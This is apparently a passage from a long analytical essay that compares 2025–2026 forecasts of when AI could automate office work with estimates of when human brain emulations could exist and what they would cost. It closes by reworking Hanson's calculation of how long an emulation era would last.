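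Existing figures suggest a mixture of weak models and limited adoption. The leading AI companies' revenue has more than quadrupled in less than a year. Some of that money comes from consumers and from firms that are new to AI, but the number of firms using AI is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast, so existing customers are probably buying much more. We would expect this if weak models had been limiting their use of AI. But most American firms in the Census figures weren't using AI at all, so their payrolls are almost no evidence of what it can do.

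## Forecasting when the gap will close

Most firms' low use of AI doesn't show when software will be able to do most paid work, so forecasters have tried to estimate the date directly. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, but they often predict different events, such as the automation of AI research, the automation of office work, or firms actually handing the work over to software.

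### From coding to all office work

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive first, probably in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

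To get these dates, the forecasters measure progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They first estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. This is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They then simulate how quickly developers will get there and how much faster research will go as AI takes over more of it. The results depend heavily on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run.

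The model originally used METR's time horizons to forecast the automated coder, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they came to prefer coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles.

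Suppose programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and an automated coder corresponds to working 9 times as fast. The gain over working without AI has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years if it doubles every six months. If an automated coder instead corresponded to working 33 times as fast, the wait would be three years. An error in the doubling time would change the forecast more. If the gain doubled only once a year, reaching 9 times would take four years instead of two.

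The November update followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They now kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, and in the median one the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The dates are fairly similar, but the methods are not independent checks because much of their data describes one company.

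Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied on 22 November that METR had measured progress towards automating AI research, and that this is not evidence that AI will then master everything else. People who expect a longer wait usually think that other kinds of work require data that AI companies can't easily collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't sure. Tadepalli's objection matters more to Hanson's claim than whether the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 or 2029, because very few people work as AI researchers.

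### Knowledge work by 2034, and time to spread

In *My AI Opinions*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander separates what AI can do from what it does. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it lacks a steady grasp of its situation and the ability to act on its own for long periods. METR's time horizons suggest that it is improving quickly at both.

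He thinks the date could be earlier if AI speeds up its own development. He thinks it could be later if computing power runs short around 2028, or if AI can't learn on the job and the notes it uses in place of memory work poorly.

Alexander estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that it lasts less than 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster. Sufficiently capable AI could also install itself and train the staff, while firms that bought computers had to hire people to run them. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap.

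Adding his two medians gives 2044, but his most likely scenario is earlier, with capable AI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. The dates differ because a long tail of late dates makes the medians later than the most likely dates.

One of his readers, in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, multiplied the two 25 percent chances and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would do half of knowledge work by 2030. That estimate is too low even if the two are independent, because it leaves out the chance that AI arrives in 2028 and spreads within two years. They probably aren't independent either, because if AI improves itself rapidly, it is likely to arrive early and to be good at helping firms adopt it.

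Alexander's dates are also not independent of the AI Futures Project's, since he says he mostly defers to the group, siding with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He was deferring to their views as of June, which have since changed a lot.

### The panel that said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They considered a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

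The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters had a median of 2047.

These dates assume it happens this century, so 2050 is too early to be the panel's overall even-odds date. Multiplying the probabilities by the 80 percent chance that it happens this century gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The dates are also for when most panellists would agree, which could be some time after the system appears.

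The panel's definition is stricter than Alexander's about ability, because it excludes software that does 95 percent of office jobs brilliantly but cannot match a good judge or diplomat. It is lenient about cost, because it would count a system that cost five times as much as an equally good worker, even though no employer would choose one.

The panel's short-range forecasts already seemed to underestimate progress before the survey ended. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

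In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. People who underestimated progress on tests may still be right about the last, hardest jobs to automate, but their record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier.

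### What revenue growth implies

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for when software could fully automate remote work. Erdil pointed out that most people would consider this aggressive. The economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years.

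Erdil sees no existing trend that would automate everything within two or three years, and he doubts that AI could keep accelerating its own development through better software alone. He also expects AI agents to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for machines. He still expects large effects in the long run. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview from the same month, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected the economy to eventually double every year, and they had founded a company, Mechanize, to automate work.

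One of Erdil's methods was to extrapolate AI companies' revenue to see when it would reach a large part of what employers now pay people. Employers should eventually pay AI companies that much if software could do most work. He expected growth to slow, as it normally does when companies get bigger. Data from the investor ICONIQ, which *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites, show that fast-growing software companies usually lose between a third and a half of their growth rate each time revenue doubles.

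The date depends almost entirely on how quickly revenue growth slows. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $131 billion a year, and their revenue would have to double nearly eight times to reach half of the world's labour income, which is about $30 trillion. If revenue keeps quadrupling every year, as it roughly did in 2026, that takes about 4 years, until around 2030. If the annual growth rate starts at the same level but falls by a third with each doubling, it takes about 13 years, until around 2040. If the rate falls by half with each doubling, it takes about 57 years, until around 2083. These figures hold the world's labour income constant.

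So far revenue growth has slowed much less than it usually does. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 percent and Anthropic's at around 800 percent, when both already had revenue in the billions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. But a rate like that is not a sound basis for extrapolation, and OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat in the autumn. Revenue growth makes a very early date believable but doesn't rule out Erdil's.

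### Institutions and weak links

Other researchers expect a long wait even if the software improves quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks the process they describe into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. The later stages take decades, and developers learn from them what to build next, so a laboratory can't rush ahead alone.

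On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position for much more capable AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone found a quicker way to test drugs and persuaded regulators to accept it. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allowed that his framework might stop applying if AI began to improve itself.

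In *Will AI Replace Workers?* (July 2026), which Huxiu published in Chinese translation, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He compares AI with speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised words with 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but company takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems kept consumers from getting much out of it for another two decades.

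The comparison is good evidence that adoption can be slow, but weak evidence about what software will be able to do. The best agent scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so a ceiling of 5 percent is hard to believe unless "fully replace" means removing whole jobs and leaving nobody to check the work.

Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result directly challenges the AI Futures Project's early dates, which require AI to do such research better than people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so they should soon know whether the chasm is still growing.

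Economists have a related argument that doesn't depend on slow-moving institutions. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, describes an economy as a chain of tasks that need one another, so that the tasks machines can't yet do limit the output of the rest. Automating most of the tasks might raise growth only a little. If AI eventually did nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that American output per person has averaged for 150 years. (After finishing the paper, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.)

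Spending moves to the tasks that still need people, so people might keep receiving at least half of all pay until machines can do nearly everything.

### How the dates have moved

Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo and Lifland doing both. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months to April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after METR's November report, but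 Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics.

The AI Futures Project has also checked its original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. The shortfall was much larger in the quantity that matters most to their model. A post at Second Thoughts noted that, by their own estimate, AI's uplift to researchers was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that point. Nine months later, they calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

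Uplift may have grown that fast, but it is very hard to measure. A forecast based on it can change by a year or more when one report comes out. When several forecasters revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

### Hanson's own date

Hanson made his median forecast of about 2150 when GPT-3 was in the news. After language models became popular, he argued in a podcast conversation (topics listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*) that automation grows steadily even though computing power grows exponentially.

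Automation can proceed at a steady pace while computing improves exponentially if tasks differ enormously in how much computing they need. Suppose 100 tasks are spread evenly across 20 steps, each requiring ten times as much computing as the one before. If computing improves tenfold every five years, machines take over five more tasks in that time, or an average of one a year, and finishing the list takes a century.

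Under the same assumptions, the date comes much earlier if computing grows faster. Erdil and Besiroglu put growth over the last ten years at nine or ten orders of magnitude. At that pace, machines would get through all 20 steps in a little over 20 years. Much of that growth came from higher spending, which developers can't keep increasing at the same rate, so growth in the coming decades should fall somewhere between that pace and the slower one. Tasks may also bunch together, in which case automation would come in bursts.

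Hanson also argued that AI is hard to maintain in the long run. As programmers keep changing an old program to suit new conditions, it becomes more tangled, until it is easier to start again. If AI systems decay in this way, developers would have to keep rebuilding abilities that software already had. The argument fits hand-written code better than language models, which developers now replace with newly trained ones every few months.

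He told AI Impacts in 2019 that evidence of important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates would influence his views. If a few changes to an ape's brain were enough to produce human intelligence, a few innovations might do the same for software. He may have revised his dates since the results of 2026, which severely test a median forecast in the next century.

### What the forecasters disagree about

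| Forecast | Milestone | Main method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | Simulating AI's effect on AI research | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Judgement, based partly on time horizons | 50% by 2034 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Revenue growth and missing abilities | Median about 2045 |
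| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Survey of a panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |
| Hanson, around the time of GPT-3 | Human-level AI | Past progress | Median about 2150 |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. The definitions matter for Hanson's claim because the first four milestones leave out physical work. Jobs that people can do from home pay slightly less than half of American wages, so the date for most jobs must be later unless robots arrive at about the same time. AI that could do all white-collar work would presumably help greatly in designing robots, but factories would still have to build them.

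Disagreements about cost probably matter less. If computing halved in price every year, a system that cost five times as much as a worker would cost the same as the worker in a little over two years. A lasting shortage of computing would make the delay much longer.

Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues more about diffusion than about ability. Diffusion has little bearing on whether software is centuries away from being *able* to do the work, but it does affect when most of the pay will go to machines.

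The disagreement about ability bears most directly on Hanson's claim, and Erdil's forecast is harder for him to reconcile with that claim than the AI Futures Project's. If AI automates its own research and surpasses everyone in 2027, Hanson can say that progress did not continue at past rates. Erdil doubts that software alone can set off such an acceleration, but he still expects remote work to be fully automatable by about 2045.

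## Estimating when emulations could exist and what they would cost

Far fewer people work on brain emulation than on conventional AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Their two hardest jobs are scanning a brain's wiring and learning how its cells respond to signals and change with experience.

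### Scanning the wiring

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry signals, and something like 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where signals pass between neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The finest branches of neurons are so thin that a scan needs pixels no wider than about 10 nanometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a hair.

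Nobody can scan a living brain in that much detail, so technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it up and photograph the pieces under microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The finished wiring map is called a connectome.

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the detailed brain maps so far, from slices a few tens of nanometres thick. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 of these microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. At that rate, a human brain, which has about 2,700 times the volume, would take about 270,000 microscope-years. The images are also grey and show little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts.

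In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in an absorbent polymer and make it swell, by up to about 20 times in each direction. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out synapses, and coloured dyes can show which proteins are present. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. Another system records data about 56 times as fast, but in far too little detail to trace every neuron.

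Nobody has yet built a system that combines the speed of the fast microscopes with the detail of the slow system, but with one, a human scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. The fast microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying enough to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. That excludes staff, chemicals, buildings and storage for more than two billion terabytes of images. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, given today's equipment costs.

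Even that figure depends on software doing almost all the checking. According to Schons, a person can need 40 hours or more to correct the tracing of one mouse neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion human neurons would take 1.7 billion people a year. PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google released in 2025, cuts the work about 80-fold, but that would still leave a year's work for 21 million people. For a human connectome to cost about $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about a cent per neuron. Checking alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Such a large fall may be possible, because tracing is a computing problem and AI is improving at it quickly.

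### Learning the rules

In 1986, biologists published the neural wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with only about 300 neurons. Forty years later, nobody has a full working emulation of it.

A wiring map shows which neurons touch but not how much each one affects the others. One team activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse.

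Researchers can try to fill in the missing values by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings from a living animal. But no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. Very different values can also produce similar activity, so a model that matches the recordings may still have the wrong values and fail when the animal does something new.

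The rules for learning are even harder to find. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but learning involves slower changes. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons gain and lose connections over days and weeks. To observe these changes properly, someone would have to examine the same synapses in full detail more than once, but the methods that show that much detail destroy the tissue.

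Most current models keep the connections fixed, which avoids the problem. An emulated accountant with fixed connections might add up a column of figures, but she could not remember a client she met that morning or learn next year's tax rules. She could not substitute for a human accountant, let alone hold a job for a whole career, as Hanson's ems are supposed to.

Slightly wrong rules could be nearly as bad as none. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, interfere with forming new memories just by acting on one type of receptor. An em with a similar built-in error might talk normally but be hopeless at most jobs, like the drugged person in Hanson's reply to Chace.

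Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Schons thinks it needs at least a wiring map, accurate activity, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, and connections that change with use. No existing model has all of these. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, includes the physicist Richard Jones's objection that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make the project infeasible. If he is right, every date and price below is far too optimistic.

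This makes the rules a more serious uncertainty than the scan. Researchers can estimate how many microscopes a scan needs and, with enough money, buy them. Finding the rules may take a million measurements or many billions, depending on biology that no one has worked out.

### Worms, flies and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues compare how much of each animal's brain researchers have mapped and recorded:

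| Animal | Neurons | Share of wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (brain) | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent, mostly unchecked | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Under a millionth, mostly unchecked | About 100 |

The best worm model they describe, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons in a virtual body and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards an attractive chemical. Real worms also learn to associate smells with food or danger. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate with more data, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

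Attempts to emulate flies have gone better. A model published in 2024 used the wiring of almost the whole fly brain and had one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. The team tested 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming in experiments, and 91 percent were right. That is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain some simple behaviour. But the simulated neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

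In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and claimed a first, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In a video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model only steers them through a handful of neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body. What the fly sees has almost no effect on what it does, and learning is largely missing. The system is therefore far from a copy of a fly, though it is useful for testing ideas.

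Better maps should help with the link between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system that *Nature* published in June 2026.

The method has to change for mice because light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a living mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons at once. They propose measuring everything in worms, fish and flies, learning to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, and then applying those predictions to mammals. No one has shown that this works for a whole brain. The detailed mouse models so far cover only pieces of the brain, such as a column of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

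Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but we can learn little about emulation from the result because it tested the computers much more than any theory of the brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of human speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. Schons explains that the team guessed the wiring from a scan of one member's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

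### When emulations could arrive

Schons led the project behind the 2025 report, so his dates are about the best informed available. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, could be built within three to eight years with around $100 million in funding. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

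He calls these dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten more years, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 more. That puts the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a vaguer but compatible estimate of "likely a few decades away".

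Older forecasts were similar. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date for emulation was 2064. Sandberg wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for emulation with Bostrom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits the date to that roadmap, but it may come from a statistical model he made later. The date falls well inside Schons's range, so nearly two decades of progress in microscopes and brain maps have not obviously brought human emulation much closer than Sandberg expected.

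Schons's date is for the first human emulations, which Schons expects to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation isn't an em by the definition used here. The difference matters a great deal for Hanson, whose ems are valuable because they arrive with a person's skills. A firm that copies an experienced tax lawyer gets a tax lawyer, but a generic emulation might need years of education first, and it could learn only if its makers had got the learning rules right.

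### What an hour of emulation would cost

The price of running an em depends mostly on memory. Schons estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) to hold the state of its neurons and synapses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. Schons gives a round figure of 20,000 chips.

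Allowing a little more room for error gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the em has to compete with a worker who costs $40 an hour:

| Chips per em | Cost per hour | Fall needed to reach $40 | Wait if prices halve yearly | Wait if prices halve every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 500-fold | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 1,000-fold | 10 years | 20 years |
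| 40,000 | $80,000 | 2,000-fold | 11 years | 22 years |

If computing prices halve every two years, the cost of running an em would fall to the level of human wages in the mid-to-late 2040s, close to Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. In that case, computing costs might not delay the em era for long once the biology was ready. But if a lucky discovery produced the first em in 2035, it would probably be a laboratory demonstration that no ordinary firm could afford.

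The cost of the scan can be spread over many copies. A $100 billion scan shared by a million copies would add $100,000 to the cost of each, about what a $40-an-hour worker earns in 15 months of full-time work.

The true cost may be higher than $40,000 an hour. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 chips for 120 hours to simulate each hour of brain time. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $3.4 million for each simulated hour, and the simulation was very crude. But most of the delay came from chips waiting for each other's messages, and Schons assumes much better hardware. Learning would also require storing more about each synapse. With 170 trillion synapses, each extra byte per synapse would take about 2,100 more H100s and add about $4,250 an hour.

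Neurons are quiet most of the time. Recordings from human brains often show them firing an average of 0.5 to 4 times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it can skip most of the arithmetic, but it still has to keep every synapse in memory. The biggest savings may therefore have to come from cheaper memory, or from finding that an em can do without many of its weaker synapses.

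Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. By his rule that cost rises in proportion to speed, it would cost $40 million an hour at today's prices. It might not be possible on this kind of hardware. If the chips exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, a thousandfold speed-up leaves a ten-millionth of a second between exchanges. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, a short distance in a building with 20,000 chips. Fast ems would need much more compact computers, or models whose parts can go longer without communicating.

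### Which comes first

As of 2024, Hanson still expected emulations to come before human-level AI, according to AISafety.info, and he guesses that emulation technology will be available within a century. That fits his median date of about 2150 for human-level AI.

Most other people who have considered the question expect the opposite order. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes an older survey by Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers chose the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the participants from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose brain emulation, but 46 percent of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Neither group consisted of neuroscientists, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion.

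The dates are better evidence. Most of the forecasts for conventional AI above fall between 2027 and the late 2050s, although they cover only desk work. Emulations would come first only if the latest of those dates and Schons's optimistic one were both right, and the first emulation were cheap, able to learn and a copy of a particular person. That is possible, but it would require emulation research to go very well and conventional AI to progress much more slowly than hoped.

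A long halt to AI development could restore Hanson's order. The halt would have to last more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic schedule, and about 40 to 70 years if the work takes as long as his error bars allow. It would also have to exempt the narrower AI that traces neurons, because mapping a human connectome without it would be prohibitively expensive. AI companies now pay for much of the progress in chips, so a halt might keep ems expensive for longer.

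Brain research could defeat the purpose of such a halt by producing brain-like AI first, which Bostrom warned about and AISafety.info describes as likely. This danger matters less for the next few years because language models have improved so much without advances in neuroscience, but it would matter again during a halt. Governments would have to let people study the brain closely enough to emulate it while stopping them from using what they learned to design new software.

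Much more money for emulation would also help. Zanichelli and colleagues think a successful mouse emulation would probably lead to very large investments in human emulation. But a field of a few hundred specialists can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at short notice, because it first has to train people and build laboratories.

If conventional AI comes first, it could bring emulations much sooner by tracing neurons, choosing experiments and writing better simulations. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of steps that depend on one another. Many of those steps involve handling tissue, which is slow because chemicals take time to soak in and cells take time to grow.

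Even if AI could do all the thinking and computing instantly, the first em might take a year, provided every step worked the first time. Scientists usually grow human neurons for experiments from stem cells, and each batch takes one to three months to mature, so growing and testing two batches might take six months. Researchers would then want to scan and emulate a mouse and compare the emulation with living mice, because a human scan that missed an important molecule would have destroyed the brain for nothing. The one-year estimate assumes that the mouse work takes three months and the human scan another three. Finishing the human scan that quickly would require about 64,000 of the fast microscopes that nobody has built yet.

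## Working out how long the gap would last after emulations

If ems come first, they hold the jobs until conventional AI catches up. In 2016 Hanson estimated that this would take ten doublings of the economy, or ten months, which would feel like at least a thousand years to a typical em. He was replying to readers who expected conventional AI within hours of the first ems.

### Hanson's calculation

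1. At past rates, conventional AI needs about three centuries to reach human level, the middle of Hanson's range.
2. Today's economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries at today's pace contain 300/15 = 20 doublings.
3. If ems arrive when software has covered half of that distance, ten doublings remain.
4. If the em economy doubles every month, ten doublings take ten months.
5. If a typical em lives through a century during each doubling, ten doublings last a thousand subjective years.

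More generally, if *R* years of progress at today's pace remain when ems arrive, the economy has to double *R*/15 times before software is ready. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait in calendar time, and multiplying that wait by an em's speed relative to a human gives the wait as the em experiences it. If the economy doubles every month, an em has to run at about 1,200 times human speed to experience a century per doubling. At Hanson's usual figure of 1,000 times, ten months would feel like 833 years.

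The 15-year doubling time slightly favors his case. World output has recently grown by closer to 3 percent a year after inflation, which doubles it in about 23 years. At that rate, 150 years of progress is 6.5 doublings instead of ten.

### Why software might keep pace with the economy

The whole result depends on Hanson's assumption that progress in conventional AI keeps its present ratio to economic growth. A doubling of the em economy would then bring as much progress as a doubling of today's economy, but in one month instead of 180.

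Hanson's reason is that economies now grow mainly through innovation. Output doubles only when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all industries. If different fields keep their relative rates of progress, AI would improve 180 times as fast in an economy that grew 180 times as fast. Growth has been fairly steady even as economies got bigger and had more to spend on research, so Hanson thinks something offsets the boost that extra resources would give to innovation, such as researchers using up the easy ideas first.

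Data on learning curves give him some support. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) lists estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, between 2 and 10 for farming, and only 0.2 for computer chips. If an industry's progress depends on how much it has produced, it would learn about as much by doubling its output in a month as by doubling it over 15 years.

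Chips improve much faster than farms on these figures, but this is consistent with Hanson's premise, because each industry can keep its own ratio to overall growth. The premise fails when an industry's share of the economy changes. Suppose the economy doubles eight times during the em era while AI development grows from 1 percent of it to 4 percent. The output of AI development then doubles ten times, so software gets ten doublings' worth of learning instead of eight. This would shorten the gap but could not come close to eliminating it.

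Recent history is stronger evidence against the premise. Over the past year, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply while the world economy grew by less than a tenth of a doubling. Economic growth also did not speed up to match the faster progress at Anthropic. So the ratio of software progress to economic growth has already changed, before anyone has made an em.

Forethought also expects software to improve faster than the physical economy grows. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but making millions of robots takes years. Software would also outpace an em economy if construction limited that economy's growth. Emulated researchers might widen software's lead, depending on how much useful progress extra researchers add.

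### Two adjustments that cancel

Hanson considered two ways ems might change the result. The first would shorten the gap. Researchers could inspect an em's simulated circuits and experiment with variations, and what they learned might help them write conventional AI. He doubted this would help much, since programmers learn little from reading other people's tangled code. But if it doubled AI's pace relative to everything else, the gap would shrink from ten doublings to five, which would span at least five subjective centuries.

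The gap would be longer if much of the em economy's growth came from making more ems, because that growth requires no new ideas. If half of the growth came from extra ems, the economy would double twice for every step of innovation. Ten steps would then take 20 doublings, or 20 months (two thousand subjective years). Applying both adjustments brings the total back to ten doublings.

Twenty doublings is probably too many, because some of today's growth also comes from extra workers and machines. If innovation supplies 80 percent of growth now and 50 percent in the em era, ten doublings at today's share equal 16 in the em era.

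Energy also limits how far extra ems can stretch the gap. In Hanson's 20 doublings, half of the growth is physical, so the physical economy becomes about a thousand times larger. If energy use grew in proportion from today's roughly 20 terawatts, it would reach more than a tenth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If innovation supplied only a quarter of growth, ten steps of innovation would take 40 doublings. The physical economy would then grow a billionfold, which is impossible on Earth unless ems learned to use vastly less energy.

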